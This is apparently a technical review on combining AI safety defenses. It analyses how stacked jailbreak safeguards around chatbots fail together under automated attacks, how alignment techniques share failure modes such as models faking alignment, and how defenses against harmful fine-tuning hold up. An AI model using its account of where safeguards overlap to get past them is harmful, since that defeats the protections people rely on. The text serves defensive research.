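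Majority voting still helped. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and found an average of 131 failures per group, compared with 387 per single program. However, one very poor program caused more than half of the individual failures, and the others averaged about 173. Voting was therefore much better at overruling one bad program than at correcting mistakes that several programs shared. The worst group failed 419 times, about as often as many of the single programs that contained the common fault.

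### Attackers who look for the overlap

In *Redundancy and diversity in security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) argued that some basic insights from reliability research also apply to security. The main difference is that an attacker can search for inputs on which all the defenses fail, however rarely random testing would produce them.

Research on image classifiers showed early on that combined defenses can fail together. An adversarial example is an image with small changes, often invisible to people, that make a classifier mislabel it. *Adversarial Example Defenses: Ensembles of Weak Defenses are not Strong* (Warren He and colleagues, 2017) examined three combinations of defenses against such images. In two, the designers had chosen components to complement each other. The third combined three separately developed detectors. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defenses and adjusts the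 attack to them, defeated all three combinations with small changes to the images.

Their result shows that several weak defenses, each of which an attacker can beat alone, may also be beatable together. It does not rule out that adding a defense can make an attack harder. Florian Tramèr and colleagues broadened the warning in 2020, when they defeated 13 published defenses in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. One of these defenses trained the members of an ensemble to make more diverse predictions, but diversity on ordinary inputs evidently did not guarantee that the members would differ on inputs an attacker chose.

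Alotaibi and Ahmed trace a related idea to research on combined classifiers from 2010 and 2014: an attacker who finds a property that all the members depend on can defeat the whole group with no more effort than it takes to defeat one. Such a property is a common cause of failure that the attacker looks for. The difficulty function in the Eckhardt–Lee model assumes a fixed mix of inputs, but an attacker can send only the hard ones.

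### Seven safeguards around one chatbot

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how far this applies to language models. They placed seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model with fairly weak safety training:

- a filter that blocks text the model finds improbable
- a simpler statistical test for unusual text
- a guard model that classifies both prompts and answers
- two probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activations at different depths
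- a system prompt that encourages refusal
- a method that runs several altered copies of each prompt and takes a majority vote

For each safeguard, an automated attack tried to obtain harmful answers to 100 harmful requests, and a separate model graded the results. Each safeguard therefore had a record of 100 ones and zeros, with 1 for a successful attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated every attack three times with new random seeds and calculated the correlation between the records of each pair of safeguards.

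Among the 15 pairs that did not include the guard model, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Two runs with no safeguard already had an average correlation of 0.62, so these figures alone do not show that the safeguards share weaknesses. The highest correlation between two safeguards exceeded this baseline by only 0.026, while the three estimates of the baseline differed by up to 0.094. No pair's correlation was distinguishable from the baseline, even when human labels replaced the grader's for the answers that a person had checked.

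The attack succeeded on 74% of requests without a safeguard, and on 72% to 75% with each of five of the seven safeguards used alone. Two safeguards that do nothing will have about the same correlation as two unprotected runs, so the correlation result partly reflects how little most of these safeguards did. It doesn't show that strong safeguards fail together. It also doesn't mean that the safeguards failed independently, which would require a correlation near zero.

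In a further test, Alotaibi and Ahmed gave every safeguard the same 800 attack prompts. The improbable-text filter and one of the probes had a correlation of exactly 1 because both were inactive and let every prompt through unchanged, not because they shared a blind spot. Detecting this required a comparison with the unprotected model on the same prompts.

The guard model, by contrast, stopped nearly everything, so its record was almost constant and its correlations with the other safeguards were between 0.01 and 0.11. The method therefore works best for defenses that fail fairly often and gives the least information about the ones a developer would most want to use.

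#### How much difficulty explains

To estimate how much of the correlation came from differences in difficulty between requests, Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for how often each request succeeded without a safeguard. This lowered the average correlation among the 15 pairs from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty accounted for 71% of the correlation. The estimate was 83% when they used a statistical model that gave every request its own difficulty.

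The share was lower with a different target model or attack. Llama-2-7b-chat, the second target, refuses harmful requests more readily than Vicuna. The second attack worked differently from the first and tried about one thirtieth as many candidate prompts.

| Target and attack | Success with no safeguard | Correlation between unprotected runs (range) | Association explained by difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
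| Vicuna, first attack | 74% | 0.62 (0.56–0.66) | 71% |
| Llama 2, first attack | 15% | 0.30 (0.17–0.50) | 34% |
| Vicuna, second attack | 22% | 0.30 (0.18–0.40) | 48% |

When few attacks succeed, a handful of requests can change the correlation considerably. After two runs on Llama 2, the average baseline was 0.50 and no pair exceeded it. A third run lowered it to 0.30, which put eight pairs above it, though still within the noise. The 71% figure therefore describes one model under one attack and isn't a valid correction for results from another experiment.

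The guard model's performance also depended heavily on the attack. It let through 3% of attempts in the first attack and 19% in the second, although the second attack had a much smaller search budget and was less successful against every other safeguard. A developer who had tested only the first attack would have seriously overestimated the guard model, which was the best safeguard in the stack.

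#### What the safeguards achieved together

Alotaibi and Ahmed then attacked several combinations as a whole. None of the four pairs they tested was better than its stronger member alone. A combination of six safeguards, without the guard model, did somewhat better than the best of the six alone. The attack succeeded on 57% of requests against the combination and 65% against the best single safeguard.

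How good that result is depends on the comparison. Multiplying the six separate success rates gives an expected rate of only 14%. The multiplicative baseline, which allows for the 26% of requests that the unprotected model already resists, is about 64%, and the six safeguards together did slightly better than that.

Alotaibi and Ahmed instead predicted that the attack would succeed on the share of requests where it had succeeded against each safeguard separately. Their prediction was 47% for the six safeguards, ten percentage points below the measured result, and was seven to nine points too low for the pairs. They attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards, but chance could explain much of it. If two attacks on the unprotected model each succeed on 74% of requests, with a correlation of 0.62, both will succeed on only about 67%. The prediction would therefore be seven points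 too low even if neither safeguard had any effect.

The full stack of seven safeguards let through 2% of the first attack, compared with 3% for the guard model alone. The other six safeguards added little protection against this attack but made the chatbot far less useful. It refused 83% of a set of harmless requests with the full stack, 26% with the guard model alone and 8% with no safeguards.

Yang found that, among checks on the actions of AI agents, a rule-based layer and a model acting as a judge failed almost independently of each other, while two model judges did not. No attacker was adapting to the checks.

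### Do alignment techniques share failure modes?

The experiments above all compare components that already exist. Dung and Mai ask more broadly under what conditions each technique for keeping advanced AI systems safe would fail, and how many of those conditions the techniques share. They compare seven techniques against seven possible failure modes, including sudden jumps in AI capability, models that pretend to be aligned during training, and safety training that generalizes in dangerous ways.

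Three of the techniques are easy to add to current training methods: reinforcement learning from human feedback, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and weak-to-strong generalization, in which a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model. According to Dung and Mai, these three share five of the seven failure modes. All three further train a pretrained model and rely on the assumption that judging an answer is easier than producing one. Combining them might therefore add less safety than one would expect from three techniques.

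One of the seven failure modes, emergent misalignment, involves fine-tuning directly. Training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. Dung and Mai judge that none of the three techniques prevents this. They think representation engineering, which finds and modifies the internal features linked to a behavior, probably could, because earlier research connected emergent misalignment to particular features. They also suggest pairing it with debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, because the two mostly have different weaknesses.

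This is a useful way to choose what to test, but it is not a measurement. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and some of their judgments are debatable. For example, they name deception and collusion as risks for iterated amplification in the text but mark it as safe from both in their summary table. A shared failure mode also does not show how often two techniques would fail together, since one might withstand a much more severe version of the same condition than the other. The case for representation engineering is weaker against someone who controls the fine-tuning, who can change the internal features the technique relies on.

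### Lessons for defenses that change weights

The Eckhardt–Lee account applies naturally to harmful fine-tuning if each input is a whole fine-tuning job, meaning the data file and the training settings. A job with a high poison ratio and learning rate will be hard for most defenses, and a mild one will be easy. If researchers test two defenses on a mixture of mild and severe jobs, the defenses' failures will be correlated even if they have nothing else in common. Comparing them on jobs of similar severity gives a better idea of whether they share a particular weakness.

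Alotaibi and Ahmed's control experiment also applies to fine-tuning defenses. Before concluding that two defended models comply with the same harmful requests because their defenses are alike, researchers should fine-tune the undefended model twice with different seeds and measure how well the two resulting models agree. They also need to check that each defense lowers the harmful score under the attack in question, since two ineffective defenses will look highly correlated.

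Littlewood and Miller's argument supports pairing defenses that are weak under different conditions, such as a data filter and an alignment-stage defense. A file of openly harmful examples may overwhelm the alignment-stage defense, but the filter should catch most of them. An attacker can disguise the examples to get them past the filter, but this may make them less effective as training data and so easier for the alignment-stage defense to withstand. Whether it does needs to be tested, and the answer probably depends on the disguise.

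The tenfold excess found in 1986 doesn't apply to these defenses, because it depended on programs that rarely failed. If two defenses each leave a harmful score of 30% when the undefended model complies with every request, the multiplicative baseline is 9%. Even if both defenses fail on exactly the same requests, the combined score is 30%, only 3.3 times that baseline.

A more basic difference is that defenses that change the same weights can affect one another, while the student programs could not. No theory of coincident failure predicts whether adding a second defense of this kind will strengthen or damage the first.

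Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes the model and any safeguard that depends on its internals. For example, a probe that reads activations may stop working once training has shifted them. Fine-tuning doesn't change a guard model with its own weights, so in a hosted service, combining such a guard with a weight-changing defense is closer to the parallel case that reliability theory describes. With open weights, the attacker can run the model without the guard.

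## Two defenses in one alignment run (Vaccine and Booster)

Vaccine and Booster are both alignment-stage defenses, and a developer can use them together in a single safety-training run. Every weight update then serves both, so they are combined far more closely than a data filter and a guard model would be. They still protect different things. Vaccine trains a model to keep giving safe answers when its embeddings are disturbed, while Booster trains it so that a step of harmful fine-tuning has less effect. A research group at Georgia Tech developed both and published the first test of the combination.

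### How Vaccine works

When fine-tuning changes a layer's weight matrix from *W* to *W* + Δ*W*, the layer's output for an input *x* shifts by Δ*W x*. *Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) attributes the loss of refusals to this shift, the embedding drift described earlier. The developer cannot know Δ*W* during safety training because the customer's data arrive afterward, so Vaccine prepares the model for the most damaging shift within a size limit.

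Let *f*(*w*, ε) be the loss on the alignment data (harmful questions paired with safe answers) when the model has weights *w* and a perturbation ε shifts the outputs of its layers. Vaccine looks for the weights that solve

min over *w* of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of *f*(*w*, ε) ]

The inner part finds the shift that makes the safe answers least likely. The outer part adjusts the weights to keep those answers likely under that shift. ρ limits the total size of the shift across all layers.

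Finding the worst ε exactly would take too long, so Vaccine treats the loss as a straight-line function of ε. The worst shift then points along the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. For layer *l*, with output *e*ₗ, it is

εₗ = ρ × (gradient of *f* with respect to *e*ₗ) / (length of the gradient over all layers)

If a toy model has two layers that each output a single number, and the gradients are 3 and 4, their combined length is 5. With ρ = 2, the perturbations are 1.2 and 1.6, and the loss rises by about 3 × 1.2 + 4 × 1.6 = 10. By the same approximation, any other shift of that total size would raise the loss less.

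Each training step needs two passes through the model. The first pass runs a batch of alignment data and calculates ε. The second runs the same batch with ε added to the layer outputs, calculates the gradient with respect to the weights, and updates them:

*w* ← *w* − η ∇*f*(*w*, ε)

where η is the learning rate. The extra pass roughly doubled the time per step for Llama2-7B, from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds.

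Vaccine's effect in the original experiments was modest. Huang, Hu and Liu fine-tuned Llama2-7B on 1,000 samples from SST-2, a set of movie-review sentences labeled by sentiment, with harmful examples mixed in. Vaccine lowered the harmful score from 52.6% to 42.8% at a poison ratio of 0.05, but only from 60.0% to 56.6% at 0.2. Raising ρ from 0.01 to 10 cut the harmful score by about ten points, but it also cut accuracy on the customer's task by about five.

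### How Booster works

Vaccine uses only safe answers. Booster also uses a set of harmful questions with harmful answers, which lets the developer simulate the attack during safety training. Let *h*(*w*) be the loss on those harmful answers. A high value means that the model is unlikely to produce them, and harmful fine-tuning works by bringing it down. To the ordinary alignment loss *f*(*w*), Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Booster*, add a penalty for how far one simulated attack step lowers *h*:

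*f*(*w*) + λ [ *h*(*w*) − *h*(*w*′) ], with *w*′ = *w* − α ∇*h*(*w*) / ‖∇*h*(*w*)‖

Here *w*′ is the weights after a step of length α in the direction that lowers the harmful loss fastest, and λ scales the penalty. If the simulated step lowers the harmful loss from 3.0 to 2.4, the bracketed term is 0.6, and with the default λ of 5 the penalty is 3. For a small step, the bracketed term is roughly α times the length of the harmful gradient. Booster therefore favors weights where the harmful loss is nearly flat, which leaves an attacker only a small gradient to follow.

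The penalty depends on how fast the harmful loss falls, not on how high it is. Huang and colleagues first tried to maximize the loss after the simulated step, but training became unstable and the model ended up repeating a single word. Models trained with Booster start fine-tuning with a fairly low harmful loss, which then falls slowly.

An exact gradient of the penalty would require second derivatives, because *w*′ itself depends on *w*. Booster ignores that dependence, which leaves the update

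*w* ← *w* − η [ ∇*f*(*w*) + λ(∇*h*(*w*) − ∇*h*(*w*′)) ]

This takes one pass on alignment data, one on harmful data, and a third on the same harmful data at *w*′. Alignment took 1.86 hours instead of 0.54, but the developer aligns the model only once, and customers' fine-tuning jobs take no longer than before.

Booster did much better than Vaccine in the main experiments of its own paper. With 1,000 fine-tuning samples and a poison ratio of 0.1, the harmful score was 33.7% without a defense, 28.3% with Vaccine and 8.3% with Booster. Booster's result depended heavily on the penalty weight λ. At λ = 0.1, the harmful score was 25.6%, hardly better than the 27.0% with the penalty switched off, and at λ = 100 it rose to 77.2%. A later section covers how Booster holds up when the attacker also tunes the attack.

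### One update with both defenses

To combine the two, Huang and colleagues replace the ordinary alignment loss in Booster's objective with Vaccine's worst-case loss. The perturbation ε doesn't appear in Booster's penalty, so the formula for the worst ε stays the same. One training step then goes as follows:

1. Run a batch of alignment data and calculate ε.
2. Run the same batch with ε added and calculate ∇*f*(*w*, ε).
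3. Run a batch of harmful data and calculate ∇*h*(*w*).
4. Move temporarily to *w*′ and calculate ∇*h*(*w*′) on the same harmful batch.
5. Return to *w* and apply the update *w* ← *w* − η [ ∇*f*(*w*, ε) + λ(∇*h*(*w*) − ∇*h*(*w*′)) ].

This takes four passes, compared with one for ordinary supervised safety training.

Huang and colleagues describe the two designs as orthogonal, meaning that a developer can combine them without redesigning either, but this does not make their effects independent. The update adds two gradients, and the sum can point in a direction that helps one defense more than the other. The steps are also largely separate, since the harmful batches run without the embedding perturbation and the calculation of ε doesn't use the harmful data.

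### The first test of the combination

Huang and colleagues compared Vaccine, Booster and the combination on fine-tuning files of five sizes. In their default setup, a tenth of each file is harmful, so the largest file contains 250 harmful examples and the smallest 50. For this test they used 500 alignment examples instead of the usual 5,000. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their harmful scores.

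| Fine-tuning samples | Vaccine | Booster | Both | Both, as a share of Booster | Undefended score at which the reductions multiply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 27.7% | 12.2% | 6.0% | 49% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 60.2% | 26.6% | 23.8% | 89% | 67% |
| 1,500 | 72.2% | 47.5% | 44.4% | 93% | 77% |
| 2,000 | 74.8% | 67.3% | 63.1% | 94% | 80% |
| 2,500 | 75.7% | 71.8% | 68.7% | 96% | 79% |

Combining Vaccine and Booster gave the lowest harmful score at every file size, and accuracy on the customer's task averaged less than one percentage point below Booster's. But most of the benefit came with the smallest file. Adding Vaccine halved Booster's harmful score at 500 samples but lowered it by only 4% at 2,500.

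It is harder to tell whether the reductions multiply, because the experiment has no undefended model. The last column gives the undefended score at which the combination would match the multiplicative baseline. The combination beats the baseline only if an undefended model would have scored lower than this. At 500 samples, the matching score is 56%.

Another experiment in the same paper, with 5,000 alignment examples, did include an undefended model. As the file grew from 500 to 2,500 samples, Vaccine alone left 33%, 84%, 84%, 90% and 98% of the undefended model's harmful score. If the reductions multiply, adding Vaccine to Booster should leave about the same shares of Booster's score. In the table, it left 49%, 89%, 93%, 94% and 96%. The similar pattern suggests that Vaccine adds little to Booster on large files mainly because Vaccine does little on large files, with or without Booster.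 The comparison is only suggestive because the two experiments used different amounts of alignment data.

Booster also weakens on larger files, so a long attack may well be a reason both defenses fail. With the paper's default settings, fine-tuning on 500 samples takes 1,000 weight updates, and fine-tuning on 2,500 takes 5,000. Vaccine prepares the model for one bounded shift and Booster for one small step, so neither simulates thousands of steps in a row. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Panacea* that models with preparatory defenses like these could still learn harmful knowledge within a few fine-tuning steps.

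#### How much of the gain could be noise

The scores in the table have no repeats or error bars, but the Booster paper includes results that can be used to estimate the noise. Booster with λ = 0, Booster with α = 0 and ordinary supervised safety training should all be the same method, yet at 1,000 samples they scored 27.0%, 31.8% and 33.7%. The paper also reports two different scores for Booster's default settings, 8.3% and 4.0%. The combination's advantage over Booster ranged from 2.8 to 6.2 percentage points, which is less than the 6.7-point gap between the highest and lowest of the three equivalent runs.

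The combination won at all five sizes, which would be unlikely if chance alone decided each comparison separately. But the five comparisons probably start from the same aligned models, one per method, so a lucky safety-training run would improve all five results together. Several safety-training runs per method would show whether the gain is real, but nobody has published them for this comparison.

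More alignment data made a larger difference than a second defense. With 5,000 alignment examples, Booster alone scored between 3.8% on a 500-sample file and 50.9% on a 2,500-sample file. It did better at every file size than Vaccine and Booster combined with 500 alignment examples. Some of the improvement could come from longer training, since more data means more updates when the number of passes is fixed. Even so, a developer with only a few hundred alignment examples should probably collect more before adding Vaccine to Booster.

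### A second test with ten prompts

In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) tested essentially the same combined step under the name VaccineBooster. They trained Llama-2-7B on 5,000 alignment examples and attacked it with 500 examples, all harmful. They then asked each model ten harmful questions and measured a moderation score and a refusal rate. The moderation score is the average rating, between 0 and 1, that OpenAI's moderation tool gave the answers in their worst category. The refusal rate is the share of answers that contain a stock refusal phrase.

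| Defense | Moderation score (lower is safer) | Refusals after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine alone | 0.411 | 30% |
| Booster alone | 0.401 | 50% |
| Both | 0.315 | 20% |
| Both, repeated run | 0.329 | 40% |

Before the attack, all the models refused every question. Afterward, the combination produced the mildest content but refused least often in the main run. Akram and colleagues suggest a trade-off in which Vaccine mostly affects what the model writes and Booster mostly affects whether it refuses. If this were right, the better defense would depend on which measure a developer cared about, and a single harmful score could hide the difference.

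The refusal rates are too uncertain to support this. With ten questions, 50% against 20% means five refusals against two. Akram and colleagues calculate that a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 35% of the time if the true rates were equal. Their 95% confidence interval for the 50% rate is 24% to 76%. In a repeat run with identical settings, the model refused four questions instead of two, which removes most of the gap to Booster. They estimate that reliably separating rates of 50% and 20% would take about forty questions per model, and separating 50% from 40% would take several hundred. More questions would not show how much the result varies between training runs.

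Another weakness of their refusal measure is that its list of phrases includes single words such as "illegal" and "harmful", so an answer that complies while mentioning that something is illegal counts as a refusal. The moderation scores vary less between the two runs of the combination, but Akram and colleagues ran each single defense only once.

Raising Vaccine's strength, ρ, from 0.5 to 4 lowered the moderation score from 0.340 to 0.221, which fits the paper's account of Vaccine. Raising Booster's strength, λ, to 0.1 also lowered the score, to 0.283, but without increasing refusals. One would expect the opposite if Booster's part of the update mainly preserved refusals.

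The Booster component may have been almost inactive in the main comparison. Akram and colleagues set λ to 0.001, which is 1/5,000 of the value Huang and colleagues used, and even λ = 0.1 had barely any effect in the Booster paper. The training settings differed, so the values may not carry over exactly. But the Vaccine component was stronger than its setting of ρ = 2 suggests, because Akram and colleagues gave every layer its own perturbation of size ρ, whereas the original method divides one perturbation of size ρ among all layers. Across the 32 layers of Llama-2-7B, the total size is 2 × √32, or about 11.

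If λ was too small to matter, "Booster alone" was close to ordinary safety training and the combination was close to Vaccine alone, so the difference between 0.411 and 0.315 would mostly reflect chance. The experiment did not include an undefended model, which would have helped to check this and is also needed to test the multiplicative baseline.

### When each defense does harm on its own

The case for combining Vaccine and Booster depends on each one helping when used alone. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) compared both with their own new defense and found that this assumption fails for Qwen-3.5-4B. They first trained the model on safe answers, with or without one of the defenses, and then fine-tuned it on 1,000 samples. The table gives the average harmful scores over three fine-tuning runs on SST-2.

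| Poison ratio | No defense | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 42.5% | 57.5% | 46.4% |
| 0.1 | 43.7% | 60.4% | 49.3% |
| 0.25 | 51.6% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| 0.5 | 54.6% | 68.8% | 66.5% |

Standard deviations across the three runs were between 1.5 and 4.6 points, so Booster's disadvantage at the lowest poison ratio could be chance. Vaccine's disadvantage of 14 points or more is too large for that. Both defenses also did worse than no defense at every poison ratio when the customer's task was news classification or math.

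On two larger models, Qwen-3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, the defenses lowered the harmful score in ten of twelve comparisons at a poison ratio of 0.5, but by seven points at most. Huang and colleagues had found a much larger reduction on an older model, Qwen2-7B, where Booster lowered the harmful score from 25.5% to 1.6% at a poison ratio of 0.1.

The comparison on Qwen-3.5-4B was not quite fair, because the models had unequal amounts of safety training. Entesari and Fazlyab trained for 20 passes through the alignment data (10,000 weight updates) with Vaccine or Booster, but for only three passes (1,500 updates) without them. The extra training could itself have done damage. Although the alignment data consist of answers labeled safe, even three ordinary passes through them made the two larger models more harmful before any attack. The harmful score of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 55.3% to 78.6%. Three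 passes lowered Qwen-3.5-4B's score from 43.0% to 35.0%, but this does not show what 20 would do.

Measuring the harmful score after twenty passes of ordinary safety training would help locate the cause. So would measuring the score of the Vaccine and Booster models before the attack, which would show whether the harm appeared during safety training or during the later fine-tuning.

Entesari and Fazlyab did not test Vaccine and Booster together. At a poison ratio of 0.5, the multiplicative baseline for the pair would be 68.8 × 66.5 / 54.6, or about 84%. This is higher than the score for either defense alone because the formula compounds harmful changes as well as helpful ones. The actual result could be quite different. But before combining the defenses, a developer should at least check that each one lowers the harmful score on the model in question, rather than rely on results from Llama2-7B.

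#### A possible conflict between perturbations

Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *OASIS*, offer a possible reason why a defense of this kind could backfire. They argue that the perturbations in existing alignment-stage defenses often conflict with the harmful gradient, which can help the model learn harmful features instead of suppressing them. Vaccine computes its perturbation from safe answers alone, so nothing in the method prevents such a conflict.

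Booster's update could have a related problem. Its ∇*h*(*w*) term alone trains the model toward harmful answers, and the ∇*h*(*w*′) term pushes the other way. If the second term does not fully offset the first, the model may still move toward harmful answers. This could explain why Booster's models start fine-tuning with low harmful loss, although Huang and colleagues did not test this.

OASIS removes the conflict by making the perturbation orthogonal to the harmful gradient. The standard way to make a vector ε orthogonal to a gradient *g* is to subtract the part that lies along *g*:

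ε − (ε·*g* / ‖*g*‖²) *g*

The method also concentrates its training on the layers that matter most for safety. *Vaccine* perturbs every layer, and *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) had questioned whether this is necessary, partly because storing a perturbation for each layer takes a lot of memory. Tang and colleagues report that OASIS lowered the harmful score by about 60% compared with competing defenses, across four models and three tasks. Since OASIS changes both the direction of the perturbation and the choice of layers, this improvement doesn't show how much the conflict matters.

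It also does not show that such a conflict caused the poor results on Qwen-3.5-4B, where Entesari and Fazlyab did not measure the directions involved. Researchers could test this with fairly little compute in the combined step, since the pass on harmful data can also produce the harmful gradient for each layer's output. They could compare that gradient with Vaccine's perturbation before applying the update. Neither published version of the combination includes this comparison.

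## Defending both the alignment run and the fine-tuning run (Antibody)

Vaccine and Booster act during alignment, before the customer's data arrive. A provider that also runs the fine-tuning can add a defense at that stage that responds to the data. If this defense removes the same share of harm from any model, the pair should score near the multiplicative baseline. If it removes a larger share from a hardened model than from an ordinary one, the two stages reinforce each other, and the pair should score below the baseline.

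Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, designed an alignment stage and a fine-tuning stage to reinforce each other in this way.

### What the alignment stage optimizes

Antibody's alignment stage looks for weights *w* around which the harmful loss *h* is flat. It measures sharpness, *s*, as the largest drop in harmful loss that an attacker could achieve by moving the weights a short distance ρ:

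*s*(*w*) = *h*(*w*) − (lowest *h* within distance ρ of *w*)

In practice, the method approximates this with Booster's penalty, *h*(*w*) − *h*(*w*′), where *w*′ is again the weights after one simulated attack step. Booster multiplies the penalty by a constant, whereas Antibody recalculates the multiplier at every training step:

λ = max(0, ξ − ∇*f*·∇*s* / ‖∇*s*‖²)

where *f* is the ordinary alignment loss and ξ is 5 in the experiments. The formula gives the update closest to ordinary safety training that still reduces sharpness by a required amount. If the two gradients are unrelated, their product is zero and λ is 5, Booster's default. If ordinary training already reduces sharpness, λ is smaller, and if it increases sharpness, λ is larger.

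The stage also includes a refusal loss, *r*(*w*′). This is the loss on harmful questions paired with generic refusals, measured after the simulated attack step, so the model learns to keep refusals likely even when an attack has begun to change it. The full objective is

*f*(*w*) + λ*s*(*w*) + 0.05 *r*(*w*′)

Nguyen and colleagues checked whether flatness has the intended effect by measuring gradients just before fine-tuning. Harmful examples had smaller gradients than benign ones after the flatness training, whereas after ordinary safety training the harmful gradients were still large compared with the benign ones. Small harmful gradients can still add up over many updates, so Antibody adds a second stage.

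### How the fine-tuning stage weights the data

During fine-tuning, Antibody gives every example in a batch its own weight. For a prompt *x* with target answer *y*, it first compares how likely the current model finds that answer and a generic refusal:

score = log [ p(*y* | *x*) / p(refusal | *x*) ]

It then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the batch total, so the weights add up to 1. The update is the weighted sum of the examples' gradients.

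Suppose a batch has two benign examples with a score of 2 and one harmful example with a score of −2. The harmful example gets a weight of 0.9%, compared with one third in ordinary fine-tuning. If its score rises to 1 because the model's refusals have weakened, its weight grows to about 16%. If its score reaches 2, its weight is one third and the defense has no effect.

The second stage depends on the first because it has no separate classifier for harmful data and relies entirely on the model's tendency to refuse. Any harmful example that gets through weakens that tendency a little, so the next one gets more weight. The refusal loss is meant to slow this feedback.

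### Main results

Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 1,000 examples with a poison ratio of 0.2. The table shows their results for GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, averaged over three random seeds.

| Model | Harmful score, no defense | Harmful score, Antibody | Accuracy, no defense | Accuracy, Antibody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 23.9% | 1.2% | 10.9% | 15.1% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 14.5% | 0.6% | 64.7% | 67.3% |
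| Gemma-2-9B | 32.1% | 0.9% | 56.7% | 57.4% |

With Antibody, Llama-2-7B's harmful score stayed between 0.9% and 1.3% as the poison ratio rose from 0 to 0.25, while the undefended model's score rose from 2.1% to 27.9%. Antibody did much worse on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, where the harmful score was 24.2% in a single run. The score was 39.5% without a defense and 11.4% with Lisa, an older fine-tuning-stage defense. Perhaps general instructions look more like harmful requests to the model than math problems do, which would make the weights less accurate, but the paper does not test this.

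Antibody also fails at high learning rates. Its harmful score begins to rise sharply at 10⁻⁴, ten times the default. A hosted provider controls the learning rate but cannot avoid the extra training time. Each customer's fine-tuning job took 0.46 hours instead of 0.26.

### An ablation with missing cells

The paper's ablation, for Llama-2-7B on GSM8K, adds Antibody's parts one after another, so it lacks two of the four scores needed for the multiplicative baseline.

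| Safety training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Weighted fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.94% | not reported |
| With flatness penalty | 13.02% | 4.44% |
| With flatness penalty and refusal loss | not reported | 1.24% |

Weighting the data clearly adds to the protection from the flatness penalty, cutting the harmful score by two thirds. It is unknown whether the penalty adds anything to the weighting, because there is no score for weighted fine-tuning of an ordinary model. If that score were about 8.2%, the two defenses' reductions would multiply exactly. If it were higher, the combination would do better than multiplying the reductions predicts, and if it were 4.44% or less, the flatness penalty would contribute nothing. For the complete method, which includes the refusal loss, both single-stage scores are missing.

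A separate experiment gives some evidence that the stages reinforce each other. When Nguyen and colleagues added the refusal loss to Booster and used ordinary fine-tuning, the harmful score fell by 41% with 1,000 fine-tuning examples, from 9.1% to 5.3%, but rose slightly with 2,000 or 2,500. With weighted fine-tuning, the refusal loss cut the score by 72% at 1,000 examples. The match isn't exact because the two comparisons set the penalty's multiplier differently. Still, the refusal loss seems to work mainly by keeping the weights used in weighted fine-tuning accurate, as its designers intended.

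### Lisa, and a complete comparison

The same paper contains all four scores for another pair, Booster followed by Lisa, which Nguyen and colleagues included only for comparison with Antibody.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, start from the idea of alternating between safety data and user data during fine-tuning. On its own, this worked poorly when most of the steps went to the user's data, because the weights moved too far before the next round of safety training. Lisa therefore adds a pull toward the point where the last switch took place. One cycle has two parts:

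1. For 100 steps, minimize *f*(*w*) + (μ/2)‖*w* − *w*_user‖², where *f* is the loss on safety data and *w*_user is where the last round on user data ended.
2. For 900 steps, minimize *L*(*w*) + (μ/2)‖*w* − *w*_safe‖², where *L* is the loss on the user's data and *w*_safe is where the safety round ended.

The pull grows with distance, like a spring of strength μ, and provides most of the protection. On Llama2-7B, averaged over five poison ratios from 0 to 0.3, the harmful score was 48.3% without a defense, 46.1% with alternation alone, 32.5% with the pull alone and 39.6% with both. The pull alone reduced task accuracy from 95.3% to 87.0%. Adding alternation brought accuracy back to 94.8% but gave up some of the safety gain.

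Lisa protects less well as the share of harmful data rises. On Gemma-3-4B, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *SafeGrad* that the harmful score with Lisa rose from 13.1% to 44.5% as the poison ratio increased from 0.05 to 0.25. They attribute this to conflicting gradients. With clean user data, the gradients for the user's task and for safety were nearly unrelated (a cosine similarity of 0.02), but with entirely harmful data they pointed partly in opposite directions (−0.16).

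#### Lisa on a model hardened with Booster

Booster should reduce this conflict because it shrinks the harmful gradients. The table gives the harmful scores at a poison ratio of 0.2, with the baseline calculated from the first three columns.

| Model and task | No defense | Booster | Lisa | Both | Multiplicative baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, SST-2 | 36.3% | 14.3% | 22.9% | 2.5% | 9.0% |
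| Llama-2-7B, AG News | 34.6% | 15.9% | 20.9% | 1.7% | 9.6% |
| Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | 23.9% | 9.1% | 5.9% | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| Qwen-2-7B, SST-2 | 33.9% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Qwen-2-7B, AG News | 31.0% | 3.5% | 15.3% | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| Qwen-2-7B, GSM8K | 14.5% | 2.2% | 3.9% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B, SST-2 | 40.8% | 28.5% | 34.7% | 4.1% | 24.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B, AG News | 39.9% | 19.2% | 33.3% | 2.9% | 16.1% |
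| Gemma-2-9B, GSM8K | 32.1% | 22.1% | 13.0% | 1.2% | 9.0% |

The pair beats the better single defense in all nine rows. It also beats the multiplicative baseline in all six rows for Llama and Gemma, sometimes by a wide margin. On Gemma with SST-2, Lisa removes 15% of the harm from an ordinary model but 86% from a model trained with Booster. On Qwen, the pair is within half a percentage point of the baseline, or about three answers out of 699, which is too small a difference to interpret.

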